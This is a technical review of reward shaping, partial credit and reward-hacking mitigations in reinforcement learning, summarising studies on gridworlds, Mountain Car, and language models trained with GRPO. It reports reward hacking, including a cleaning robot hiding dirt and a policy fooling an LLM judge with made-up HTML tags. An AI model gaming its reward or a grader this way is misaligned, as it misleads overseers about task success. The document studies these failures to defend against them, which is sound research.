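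The agent gains nothing from such a bonus in the long run, so the bonus helps only until the agent has learned this. Forbes and colleagues chose a late deduction partly because it makes the connection hard to learn. They also tested earlier deductions in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was a constant divided by the number of visits to the current state in that episode, which made dawdling worthwhile. With the largest bonus they tried, the results after 10 million steps were:

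| Treatment of the bonus | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 634.8 |
| Ordinary bonus | 62.0 |
| Taken back at the end of the episode | 634.7 |
| Taken back at the end, with the average bonus subtracted | 51.2 |
| Taken back ten steps later | 37.6 |
| Taken back one step later | 35.7 |

The agent with the ordinary bonus reached the goal but wasted time on the way. Taking the bonus back at the end of the episode prevented learning altogether, even though the guarantee applied. Forbes and colleagues had warned that one huge deduction on the last step could teach an agent that ending an episode is bad, and reaching the goal ends the episode. Subtracting the average bonus from each bonus reduced the problem. The one-step version found the shortest routes but took about five times as long to converge as the ten-step version. Each result seems to come from a single training run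 with 16 parallel processes, so small differences in the table mean little.

Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling such bonuses at the end of every episode, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next one. They define the potential over everything the agent has experienced in training, and require that it never falls and has an upper limit. One example is the number of different levers the agent has tried. Because of the limit, the bonus eventually shrinks towards zero. From some point in training onwards, the best policy under the shaped reward is therefore almost optimal for the task, but this isn't guaranteed earlier in training.

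They tested the idea on Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up to a flag and has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The car gets a reward of −1 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. They compared three kinds of shaping, averaging the results over ten runs. When the car was rewarded directly for its distance from the bottom of the valley, it avoided the flag and kept collecting the reward. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential didn't cause this problem, but it didn't help the car learn either, possibly because the car lost reward for every metre it rolled back, and it has to roll back to succeed. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training helped the car learn sooner without leading it to avoid the flag. This distance was smoothed so that one lucky run didn't count in full.

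Extensions of the theorem can easily lose its guarantee. Forbes and colleagues report that Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for converting ordinary rewards into potentials that depend on actions. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues proved that this method preserves the optimal choice only for the first action of an episode.

### A wrong task reward stays wrong

The theorem relates the shaped reward to the task reward, so if the task reward is itself a poor proxy, potential-based shaping preserves the wrong target. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small test of this. A robot on a five-by-five grid can pick up dirt and carry it to a bin, or hide it under a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that look clean, and the training reward is the change in that count. The true reward counts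 only dirt that reaches the bin.

Osei added a potential equal to minus the distance to the robot's next target, which was the nearest dirt or, if the robot was already carrying some, the bin. The potential therefore guided the robot through the intended job. After 500 episodes of training, it nevertheless scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor and 0 on the true reward. It had covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. (The reported numbers don't quite add up, because a score of 23 means that three dirty cells had been cleared and Osei's accounting lists two, but nothing reached the bin on either count.)

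A simple bonus for each delivery would not have been potential-based, and it would have changed the best policy for the better. Osei's remedy also deliberately changes the target, by subtracting 2 whenever the robot covers dirt or is still carrying some when the episode ends. With this penalty, the second robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. According to Osei's accounting, it was still carrying a third at the end, so the claim that the penalty eliminated both kinds of gaming is too strong. This robot also trained for 800 episodes and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

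In this grid, the sensor's count always rises by the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events. A designer who can detect every penalised event can therefore calculate the true reward by subtraction. The penalty works so well because the designer already knows what the sensor misses, and because both robots trained on one fixed layout.

### A diversity bonus that doesn't cancel

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, applied the theorem to language models. Their method, DIVER, samples eight answers to each mathematics problem and gives a bonus to answers that differ from the others. One version of the bonus measures how little the wording overlaps, and another measures the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer. Hu and colleagues treat the diversity of the text so far as a potential and cite the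 theorem to show that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

Their potential isn't zero at the end, however. The potential of the bare question is zero, so for an answer o that is T tokens long the shaping rewards add up to

γᵀd(o)

This is the leftover term that Grześ identified. With γ = 1, the supposedly neutral shaping is a bonus for a diverse answer, and it can change which answer is best. Setting the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee, but every answer to a question would then receive the same total shaping reward. They train with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward, so the shaping would have no effect.

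Hu and colleagues don't rely on the theorem in practice. They warn that a model may still pursue diversity at the expense of correctness, since diversity is much easier to achieve, especially on hard problems. They therefore cap the bonus, reduce its weight during training and give it only to correct answers. When they gave it to all answers, or only to wrong ones, the answers became extremely long and test results fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the answers from getting longer, but accuracy remained poor.

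The bonus is fairly safe because only correct answers can receive it. A correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so diversity can't make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. The restriction also prevents GRPO's normalisation from amplifying the bonus when every answer in a group is wrong. The bonus can still favour an unusual correct solution over a plain one, as Hu and colleagues intended. With these restrictions, their best version averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for a similar GRPO run without the bonus.

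## Partial credit and local optima

A learner can settle on the wrong behaviour even when the intended behaviour would earn the highest reward. A common cause is partial credit, which is reward for meeting only some of the conditions for success. Partial credit gives an unskilled learner a score it can improve, but the easiest improvements may lead to behaviour from which success is harder to reach.

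### Close to the goal, on the wrong side of a wall

Suppose a robot starts at one end of a U-shaped corridor and its goal is the other end. The two ends are 2 m apart, with a wall between them, and the way round takes the robot up to 10 m from the goal. If the reward depends on how close to the goal the robot ends up, every short trip along the corridor scores worse than staying put. Researchers call such a reward deceptive.

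Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied deception in evolutionary search, which repeatedly copies the best-scoring controllers in a population with small random changes. They argued that a measure of progress can steer the search away from its objective. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the objective and favours controllers that behave differently from earlier ones, which in a maze means ending up where few others have. They found that novelty search did significantly better than search for the objective in a maze and in teaching a two-legged robot to walk. On harder mazes, novelty search nearly always succeeded, while search for the objective nearly always failed.

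*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes more generally that the more ambitious an objective is, the less informative its gradient is. This seems plausible for goals whose early stages look nothing like the finished result. However, a maze is a favourable case for novelty search, because its walls limit where an agent can end up.

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, kept the distance reward and tried to remove its dead ends. Their starting point was a reward paid at the end of the episode. If the agent finishes in state s, at a distance d(s, g) from the goal g, the reward is

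1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, and −d(s, g) otherwise

where δ is how close counts as success. Every failure scores below every success, so reaching the goal is still the best outcome. That doesn't make it the best thing for a clumsy agent to attempt. In the U-shaped corridor, suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot 10 m from the goal. Staying put scores −2, so the attempt is worthwhile only if

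p − 10(1 − p) > −2

which means that p must be above about 0.73. The robot can't become that reliable without practising a route that the reward discourages.

### Using a second attempt to find the dead end

Trott and colleagues' method, Sibling Rivalry, runs the same policy twice from the same start towards the same goal. Each run treats the other's final position, ḡ, as a place to avoid. A run that fails now earns

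min(0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ))

while success still earns 1. Suppose both robots stay at the start of the U-shaped corridor. Each is 2 m from the goal and 0 m from the other, so each earns −2. If one of them instead gets partway round and stops 6 m from the goal and 5 m from the start, it earns −1. Under the plain distance reward it would have earned −6, but now leaving the dead end scores better than staying there with the other robot. With straight-line distances this always holds to some extent. By the triangle inequality, a robot whose sibling is stuck 2 m from the goal can't score below −2, wherever it goes.

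The reward for the robot that stayed behind rises to 0 because its sibling is now 5 m away. Learning from that run would reinforce staying put, so the algorithm leaves out the run that ended closer to the goal, unless that run succeeded or the two runs ended within a chosen distance ε of each other.

Once the policy usually succeeds, the sibling's final position is close to the goal, so the two distances nearly cancel and a failure gets a reward of about 0. The reward then becomes the original sparse one, without needing a schedule to phase out the extra term.

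Trott and colleagues ran each experiment five times. An ordinary policy-gradient learner with the distance reward never reached the goal in either a two-dimensional maze or a U-shaped maze with a simulated four-legged robot. With Sibling Rivalry, it reached the goal in every run of both. With a curiosity bonus for unpredicted states, it reached the goal in only two of the five robot runs. Hindsight Experience Replay, which learns from failures by treating the state reached as the goal, succeeded in one run of the two-dimensional maze. In the robot maze, it found the goal in three runs but never became reliable.

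A third task shows that an agent can get stuck in a behavior as well as in a place. The agent moves around a 13-by-13 grid of pixels, which all start off, and switches pixels on or off to copy a target picture. The distance is the number of pixels that differ, and the agent never has to increase it on the way to the target. But if the target has ten of the 169 pixels on, switching a random pixel at the start makes the picture worse about 94% of the time, so the agent soon learns not to switch pixels at all. With the plain distance reward, it never made progress. Similarly, an agent that was supposed to copy a structure in the video game Minecraft stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Sibling Rivalry prevented both failures.

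The pixel task also weakens the case for relying on novelty. The curiosity bonus failed there because an agent can produce many different pictures without learning how they relate to the target. Agents trained with Hindsight Experience Replay, which had performed poorly in the mazes, learned the task quickly.

Sibling Rivalry still needs tuning. In the longest U-shaped maze Trott and colleagues tried, nearly every point was further from the goal than the dead end, and success depended strongly on ε. The range of suitable values shrank as distance to the goal became a worse guide to progress. On the pixel and Minecraft tasks, the method worked best when it learned from both runs every time. It also requires an environment that can repeat the same start and goal, which is easy in a simulator or with a language-model prompt but harder with a physical robot.

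### Why likely, mediocre outputs grow first

Language models can also stall on answers that are good enough to beat the average reward. With a softmax policy, an answer's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, so the logit of a common answer can grow faster than that of a better but rarer one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses how long this can delay learning the better answer, and when a deliberately inaccurate reward would shorten the delay.

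Suppose a model can give three outputs to a prompt, with the rewards and starting probabilities below. The average reward is 0.01 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.8 − 0.69 × 1 = −0.44.

| Output | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Initial growth of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 1.44 | 0.0144 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 | 0.8 | 1.24 | 0.372 |
| Bad | 0.69 | −1 | −0.56 | −0.386 |

The mediocre output's logit grows about 26 times as fast as the best one's. Both outputs have rewards so far above the average that their advantages are similar, so the mediocre output's logit grows faster because that output is more probable.

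As training continues, the mediocre output replaces the bad one. The best output's probability first rises from 1% to about 1.1% as the bad output becomes less likely, then falls to about 0.04%. By then the average reward is close to 0.8, so the best output's advantage is only about 0.2. Its growth depends on that advantage multiplied by its tiny probability, so it hardly grows at all.

Now suppose the designer wrongly scores the mediocre output −1, the same as the bad one. The average falls to −0.98, and only the best output has a positive advantage (1.98). Its logit grows at 0.0198, while the mediocre output's logit shrinks at 0.006. The growth rule, with exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.1, gives roughly the following training times until the model produces the best output 90% of the time:

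| Score given to the mediocre output | Training steps |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 140,000 |
| 0.5 | 18,000 |
| 0 | 3,000 |
| −1 | 400 |

Even a score of 0 is well above the starting average, so the mediocre output still takes over at first, and its logit grows about 12 times as fast as the best output's. But the best output then scores a full point higher, so the model switches to it much sooner. In this example, a steeper step from mediocre to best helps, and generous partial credit causes the delay by making that step shallow.

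Reward variance at the start of training wrongly predicts training speed here. The variance is 0.70 when the mediocre output scores 0.8 and 0.04 when it scores −1, yet training is about 350 times as fast in the second case. Shang and colleagues point out the same reversal in their theorem. Training speed depends on the variance later in training, which collapses when the model gives the mediocre output nearly every time.

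### How long the delay can last

The theorem compares training on the true reward with training on a proxy that is identical except that it gives the mediocre output the lowest score. Let q be the initial probability of the best output. The time to reach nearly the best possible true reward is

at least c · q^(−14/13) with the true reward

at most C · q^(−1) with the altered proxy

where c and C don't grow or shrink with q in a way that affects the comparison. As q approaches zero, the difference between the two times grows without limit. For any delay one cares to name, a sufficiently rare best output produces a longer one.

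In the proof, the best output's probability falls while the mediocre output's logit grows faster. Shang and colleagues show that it keeps falling until the total probability of all outputs except the mediocre one is on the order of q^(14/13). A softmax policy that almost always gives the same output has almost no gradient, so escaping takes time at least on the order of 1/q^(14/13). With the altered proxy, only the best output has a positive advantage, and its probability rises from the start.

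The exponents 14/13 and 1 are close, so the bounds alone guarantee only a slowly growing ratio between the two training times. If the best output becomes ten times rarer, the ratio of the bounds rises by about 20%. In the three-output example, the ratio of training times grows much faster. When the best output's starting probability is 0.1% instead of 1%, training on the true reward takes roughly 100 times as long, while training with the mediocre output's reward set to −1 takes less than 10 times as long.

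The assumptions are strict. There is one prompt with a finite set of outputs, each with its own separate logit, and training uses exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The mediocre output has a positive reward, and all the bad outputs share a reward of zero or less. The starting probabilities must also lie in a narrow range. If the best, mediocre and bad outputs have rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best output must start with a probability below about one in a million, and the bad outputs must start with a combined probability of 4% to 8%. The model must therefore already give the mediocre output more than 90% of the time.

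The three-output example doesn't meet these conditions, and neither do Shang and colleagues' simulations, in which the mediocre output started at 50% and the best at 5%, 10% or 15%. The stall appeared in every simulation and lasted longer when the best output was rarer. It also appeared when the learner estimated the gradient from sampled outputs. The stall therefore seems to occur in more cases than the proof covers.

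A small shift towards the best output would very slightly raise the expected reward of a model in this position, so the model isn't strictly at a local optimum. In practice, this hardly matters if the training budget runs out before the model reaches the best output.

### When a mediocre output is a stepping stone

Real outputs don't have independent logits. A change that makes one answer more likely usually affects others too, and this can turn partial credit from a hindrance into a help. Shang and colleagues represent each output by a list of numbers, its feature vector φ(y). The effect of one output on another depends on the inner product of their vectors, which is positive if the same parameter changes favour both. The logit of the best output b then grows at the rate

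π(b)A(b)‖φ(b)‖² + Σ π(y)A(y)⟨φ(y), φ(b)⟩

where A is the advantage and the sum runs over all the other outputs. The first term is the best output's own contribution, and the second is what it gains or loses from the rest.

In the three-output example, suppose all the vectors have length 1 and the bad output's vector has an inner product of 0 with the other two. If the inner product of the best and mediocre outputs is 0.1, the best output's logit initially grows at a rate of 0.0144 + 0.1 × 0.372, or about 0.052, and more than two thirds of this growth comes from the mediocre output. If the inner product is −0.1, the best output's logit initially falls at a rate of about 0.023, even though that output has the highest advantage.

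When the inner product is negative, Shang and colleagues prove that the delay is longer than before and that, for some starting policies, the model's reward never rises above the mediocre level. When it is strongly positive, and the vectors' lengths meet further conditions, the mediocre output no longer delays learning. Scoring that output low can then seriously harm learning, because making it less likely also makes the best output less likely. If the two are similar enough, the best output never becomes more likely than the mediocre one.

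An almost complete proof and a complete one probably share most of what a model has to learn, so rewarding the first should help with the second. A lucky guess may earn the same partial credit without helping the model learn to write a complete proof. Designers can't easily measure how much two answers overlap in this way in a large network before training, so the theory is better at explaining why partial credit sometimes works than at predicting whether it will work in a given case.

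### Harmful, benign and beneficial reward errors

If a wrong score can speed up learning, counting a proxy's errors is a poor way to judge it. Shang and colleagues sort errors by their effect on the true reward during training:

| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the model may learn the bad output |
| A bad output that is likelier than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful: the model may stall on it |
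| An output gets a wrong score, but one below the initial average | Benign, unless the output is actually the best |
| A very unlikely output gets a wrong score | Benign |
| A mediocre output that is likelier than the best one gets a low score | Beneficial: the model avoids stalling on it |

The case in the second row is easy to miss. A designer who checks only that the best output still scores highest will find nothing wrong, but the model may produce the bad output throughout training.

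The categories depend on the starting policy as well as the reward. The same error can be benign for a model that never gives the affected output and harmful for one that gives it often. The categories also assume that outputs aren't too closely related. When the best and mediocre outputs are very similar, the beneficial error in the last row becomes harmful.

The claim about unlikely outputs holds only for a limited time. Suppose the wrong scores are off by at most 1 and feature vectors have length at most 1. To guarantee that after T units of training the policy differs by at most ε from one trained on the true reward, the affected outputs must start with a total probability of at most

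2ε / e^(10T)

For ε = 0.01, this is about one in a million when T is 1 and about four in a hundred billion when T is 2. The bound is probably much stricter than necessary, but it has to shrink with T somehow, because a high-scoring exploit that the model almost never produces at first can still come to dominate its outputs if training goes on long enough.

Shang and colleagues also used the categories to improve the standard accuracy score for reward models. Their version doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the answers that should have lost score below the model's average, since training shouldn't make such answers more likely. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model as the true reward. The new score usually predicted the gain in true reward better than standard accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was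 sometimes negative. One reward model, internlm2-1.8b-reward, ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly and scored 85.0% on the new measure, but training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with it reduced the true reward by 1.9. The other 12 reward models all raised the true reward, including four that scored lower on the new measure. The categories describe real effects but omit much of what makes a reward model useful.

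### Half a point for each instruction

Shang and colleagues tested this more directly on tasks with several conditions. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same pair of instructions to each. One pair required the model to begin its response with a verb and to start each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Another required exactly 13 numbers and a new line for every word. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, either giving 0.5 for each instruction followed or giving 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

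When the model started out noticeably better at one of the two instructions, the partial-credit reward could teach it to follow only that one. The model settled on responses that earned 0.5, although 1 was available, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it to follow both. When the model initially followed the two instructions about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct behaved in much the same way.

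In the main experiment with unequal instructions, the all-or-nothing reward taught both instructions in only about half of the runs. In the rest it taught neither, because the model had produced too few fully correct responses to learn from. Partial credit that reliably teaches one instruction may be preferable to a reward that fails to teach either about half the time. Shang and colleagues also tried several pairs of instructions and reported those that showed representative behaviour, so the results can't be used to estimate how often each outcome occurs in general.

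For other pairs, the model quickly learned to follow both instructions under partial credit, even though one started out much easier. The all-or-nothing reward sometimes succeeded on these pairs and sometimes failed. The failures often occurred when the model almost never followed both instructions at the start.

A simple model helps to explain these exceptions. Suppose a language model could adjust its success at each instruction separately, following the easy one with probability p and the hard one with probability h. The expected reward is (p + h)/2 with partial credit and ph with all-or-nothing reward. The gradients for the hard instruction's logit are then

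0.5 · h(1 − h) with partial credit

p · h(1 − h) with all-or-nothing reward

Partial credit gives the stronger push while p is below 0.5. Once the easy instruction is mastered, partial credit still pushes half as strongly as the other reward, so an uneven start alone doesn't cause a stall in this model.

A stall lasts only if the instructions conflict in some way. A model that learns to write fluent sentences beginning with a verb may become less likely to try the strange word order that the alphabet rule requires. Learning the easy instruction then lowers h, much as the mediocre output displaced the best one. It seems sensible for a designer to check both how often the model follows each instruction and whether learning the easy one makes attempts at the hard one rarer.

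### When full success never turns up

A policy can learn from all-or-nothing reward only if it succeeds at least occasionally. Shang and colleagues sampled 96 responses to each of 16 prompts at every training step, for a total of 1,536 per step. If one response in a thousand is fully correct, a step contains 1.5 successes on average. If one in a million is correct, a success occurs about once every 650 steps, and their training lasted for 1,000 steps.

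Partial credit is the obvious remedy, and there is some evidence for using it temporarily. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues on models that initially had almost no chance of producing a fully correct output. Training them with partial rewards first and all-or-nothing rewards later gave better results than using all-or-nothing rewards from the start. Partial rewards make success frequent enough for the model to learn from, and the later switch removes the reward for outputs that are only partly correct.

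But a bonus can restore the training signal without making success more likely. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model to repair bugs in whole software repositories. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, and the model issued commands over about ten turns to find and fix each fault. The original reward depended on whether the repair passed its tests. Since nearly every attempt failed, most groups of attempts received only zero rewards and gave no update.

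Verma added bonuses for signs of progress, such as editing a file, running the tests and producing a set of changes. The bonuses removed the all-zero groups and kept training stable. However, when the last run stopped at step 146, only about 5% of attempts passed any test. According to Verma, the model had learned to make more edits and run more tests but had gained no new ability to fix bugs.

The bonuses were reasonable in that repairing a program requires changing a file, but almost any change earned one, even a useless change. When every attempt in a group failed, all the differences in reward came from the bonuses, and GRPO's normalisation amplifies such differences. The updates therefore favoured the failed attempts that showed the most activity. A bonus for each additional test passed would have followed the task more closely, although an attempt can pass an easy test without addressing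 the bug.

Verma's explanation doesn't fit the numbers perfectly. If the model had kept improving at earning the bonuses, the average reward should have risen, but it stayed flat at about 0.18. Perhaps the model had already collected most of the available bonuses or had mostly stopped learning. There were also only about 280 repair tasks, and a single reward at the end of ten turns gives little information about which turn mattered, so better bonuses might not have been enough.

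Verma concludes that this model succeeded at such repairs too rarely for sparse rewards to improve it, though he stresses that it can do easier coding tasks. He recommends on-policy distillation, in which the model (the student) makes its own attempts and a stronger model supplies a target probability for every token, so the student gets detailed guidance even when it always fails. Verma has so far tried the method only on school mathematics problems, most of which the student could already solve. The student gained about one percentage point, too little to count as evidence, so it is unknown whether the method would work on the repair task.

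### Choosing between partial and full credit

A designer can learn a lot by sampling the untrained model a few thousand times and counting how often it meets each condition and how often it meets all of them.

If full successes appear in most training batches, all-or-nothing reward is usually safer, especially when partial successes are far more common, because it removes the incentive to settle for partial success. It also makes sense when the easiest way to earn partial credit leads away from a full solution, such as guessing instead of reasoning.

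Partial credit is worth trying when full successes are absent or extremely rare, as long as it rewards something that makes success more likely. It is most useful when the conditions for success are about equally hard or when the same skill helps with all of them. Credit for a condition that the model already meets nearly every time adds little, so the designer can drop it or give it only when the model also meets a harder condition. Sampling more responses, starting with easier tasks or training first on worked examples may also produce the missing successes without changing the reward.

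Once full successes appear regularly during training, the designer can reduce partial credit and track the rate of full success as well as the average reward. In the instruction experiment, a model that always follows the easy instruction and never the hard one averages 0.5. So does a model that follows both instructions half the time and neither the other half, but only the second model has found the behaviour the designer wants.

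## Sharp reward peaks and exploitation

The true reward often isn't available during training, so designers can't count full successes to check whether a policy has learned something else. Some researchers have therefore looked for a warning sign in the proxy reward itself. They suspect that a policy exploiting an error in the proxy usually sits on a sharp peak, where a slight change to the policy would lose much of the reward.

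*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea as follows. The true reward changes little between similar outputs, so a proxy that jumps between two similar outputs must be wrong about them. A policy at a flat optimum rarely produces such pairs, and penalising the size of the policy gradient steers training towards flat optima.

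### When a jump must be an error

Suppose two summaries of an article differ by one comma. People would probably prefer each about half the time. If a reward model gives one summary a score of 3 and the other 1, the gap is almost certainly a mistake.

Reward models usually convert a difference in score, x, into the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A reward difference of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 means 88%. The preference loss measures how badly these probabilities fit people's choices. It is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the choice people made. Even the true reward has some loss, because people's choices are partly random, so the relevant quantity is how much the model's loss exceeds the true reward's loss.

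Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between outputs. They then look for sharp pairs, which are two outputs at most δ apart whose proxy rewards differ by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. If P is the probability that two outputs sampled from the policy form a sharp pair, then

excess preference loss ≥ 2 · [p(K) − p(Lδ)]² · P

Suppose Lδ is 0.2 and K is 2. People prefer the better output of a sharp pair at most 55% of the time, but the proxy implies at least 88%. The difference is at least 0.33, so each sharp pair contributes at least 2 × 0.33², or about 0.22, to the excess loss. If one pair in ten is sharp, the excess is at least 0.022. For comparison, a reward model that always predicts 50% has a total loss of 0.69.

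The proxy in this example may still rank the two outputs correctly and only exaggerate a slight difference between them. This can still affect training, but the worse output in a sharp pair doesn't necessarily get the higher reward.

### From flat optima to fewer jumps

The third premise connects the policy's parameters to its outputs. Ackermann and colleagues prove their result for a simplified policy that picks an average output and adds normally distributed random noise Z. A small change in the parameters shifts the average output slightly. At a flat optimum, the expected reward hardly falls whichever way the average shifts, so the proxy can't be very steep there.

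They also assume that the proxy's slope changes by at most β per unit of distance. If G is an upper limit on the slope at the average output, there can be no sharp pairs within a distance

r = (K/δ − G) / β

of it. A sharp pair then needs at least one output outside this radius, so

P ≤ 2 · Pr(‖Z‖ > r)

A flatter optimum gives a smaller G and a larger r, and therefore a lower limit on the number of sharp pairs.

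Flatness matters less here than it seems to, however. The proof assumes that the parameters can move the average output in any direction. For a single prompt, the expected reward at an exact maximum then has no slope in any direction, whether the peak is sharp or flat. The part of G that depends on flatness is an upper limit on this slope, which is already zero. The limit on sharp pairs would therefore hold without the flatness condition, and depends mainly on β and the amount of noise.

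The two results together also don't guarantee a small error. A flat optimum has few sharp pairs, and many sharp pairs mean a large error, but a proxy with no sharp pairs can still be badly wrong because it can rise smoothly towards the wrong output. Ackermann and colleagues accept this and claim only to address errors caused by sharpness. They also acknowledge that their theory applies to continuous outputs, so for language models, which produce discrete tokens, they rely on experiments.

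### Penalising the gradient

Gradient regularisation replaces the expected proxy reward J with

J(θ) − (ω/2) · ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where ω sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, however sharp, so the penalty can't push a policy off a peak it has already reached. It acts on the way up. With a single parameter, the slope of the new objective is

J′(θ) · [1 − ωJ″(θ)]

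where J′ is the slope of J and J″ is the rate at which that slope changes. Where the climb is getting steeper, J″ is positive and the update shrinks. If J″ is greater than 1/ω, the update reverses. Where the climb is levelling off, the update grows. A policy can therefore approach a broad hill normally but has difficulty entering a region where the reward suddenly shoots up.

Calculating J″ directly would take too much computation for a large network. Ackermann and colleagues calculate the gradient, move the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, and calculate the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients gives the correction. They use the same sampled answers for both calculations, so the extra computation is modest. In one set of experiments, the penalty raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

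### Resetting the reference model

Before testing the penalty, Ackermann and colleagues studied a less direct way to reach flat optima: reference resets, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025. The current policy periodically replaces the starting model as the reference for the KL penalty, and training continues well after the reward has stopped rising. Previous work suggests that ordinary gradient descent tends to drift towards flatter regions in this late phase.

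The test task was to summarise Reddit posts. As in Razin and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, so the researchers could measure the proxy's errors throughout training. They estimated sharpness by making 32 random changes to the parameters and recording the largest drop in reward.

After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient norm fell, and both the sharpness and the preference loss fell with it. The proxy thus became more accurate on the policy's own summaries during the same periods in which the policy moved to flatter regions. The final policies were also better in three of four cases, as measured by how often the true reward preferred their summaries to human ones:

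| Model | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets seem to do more than weaken the KL penalty. In theory, the best policy after k rounds with a penalty of λ is the same as the best policy with a fixed reference and a penalty of λ/k. In practice, resets did better than any fixed penalty tested. They also did better than a penalty that decreased during training, which itself did better than a constant one. Some of the best evidence for the argument comes from a comparison in which training with and without resets reached a similar proxy reward after 1,200 steps, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets.

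### Chat answers, formats and a fooled judge

Ackermann and colleagues then tested the explicit penalty on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward models and later compared the policies' answers with reference answers. These were the win rates for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes:

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
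| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The advantage over the KL penalty is small except in the largest model. Ackermann and colleagues also ran the whole process three times with the 1.5B model, training a new reward model each time. The gradient penalty performed best in two runs. In the third, which had the most accurate reward model, resets reached 42.4% and the gradient penalty 40.2%. This fits the argument, since avoiding a proxy's errors helps a policy less when there are fewer of them.

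Another experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward included up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for format, so a wrong whole number in perfect format earned 3 of the 5 points. Without regularisation, the 0.5B model focused too much on format. With the gradient penalty, it followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems. Ackermann and colleagues call the excessive focus on format a kind of reward hacking. But a correct answer in the right format still scored highest, so this case is closer to the stall on easy instructions that Shang and colleagues found.

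They then used a language model, Qwen2.5 1.5B-Instruct, instead of a rule to check answers. This judge took the problem, the correct solution and the policy's answer as input and gave a score from 1 to 5. The policy soon learned to add unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags, which earned high scores for wrong answers. The judge's scores rose sharply, while true accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The gradient norm began to rise at about the time the exploitation started.

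| Training | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The 1.5B model trained without regularisation went from solving more than a third of the problems to solving almost none. The gradient penalty prevented this, but the weak judge's errors still hurt performance. The smaller model did 15 points worse with the judge than with the rule, and the larger one did 8 points worse.

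The gradient penalty also helped on MATH with a rule-based reward, raising overall accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. Most of the difference came from harder problems. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the problems rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with the penalty and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without it. No judge was fooled in this experiment, so the penalty seems to have benefits largely unrelated to errors in the proxy.

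### A bonus word and a sharp mountain

An earlier forum post, *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, started from a similar intuition. Good writing depends on the combination of many words, so if using one word more often greatly raises a policy's reward, the reward is probably flawed. At each position, the method compares the advantage of the most probable token with that of the tokens the policy sampled. If the most probable token's advantage is much larger, training makes that token less likely.

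The experiment used GPT-2 small, which completed the phrase "Of the existential philosophers,". The reward measured how positive the text was, on a scale from about −0.5 to 0.5, but any text containing the word "Nietzsche" scored 1. The author trained 50 agents with the new method and 50 with ordinary reinforcement learning. "Nietzsche" appeared in 26% of outputs from agents trained with the new method and 85% of outputs from the ordinary agents. The two groups' scores without the "Nietzsche" bonus did not differ significantly (a difference of −0.002, with a margin of 0.025).

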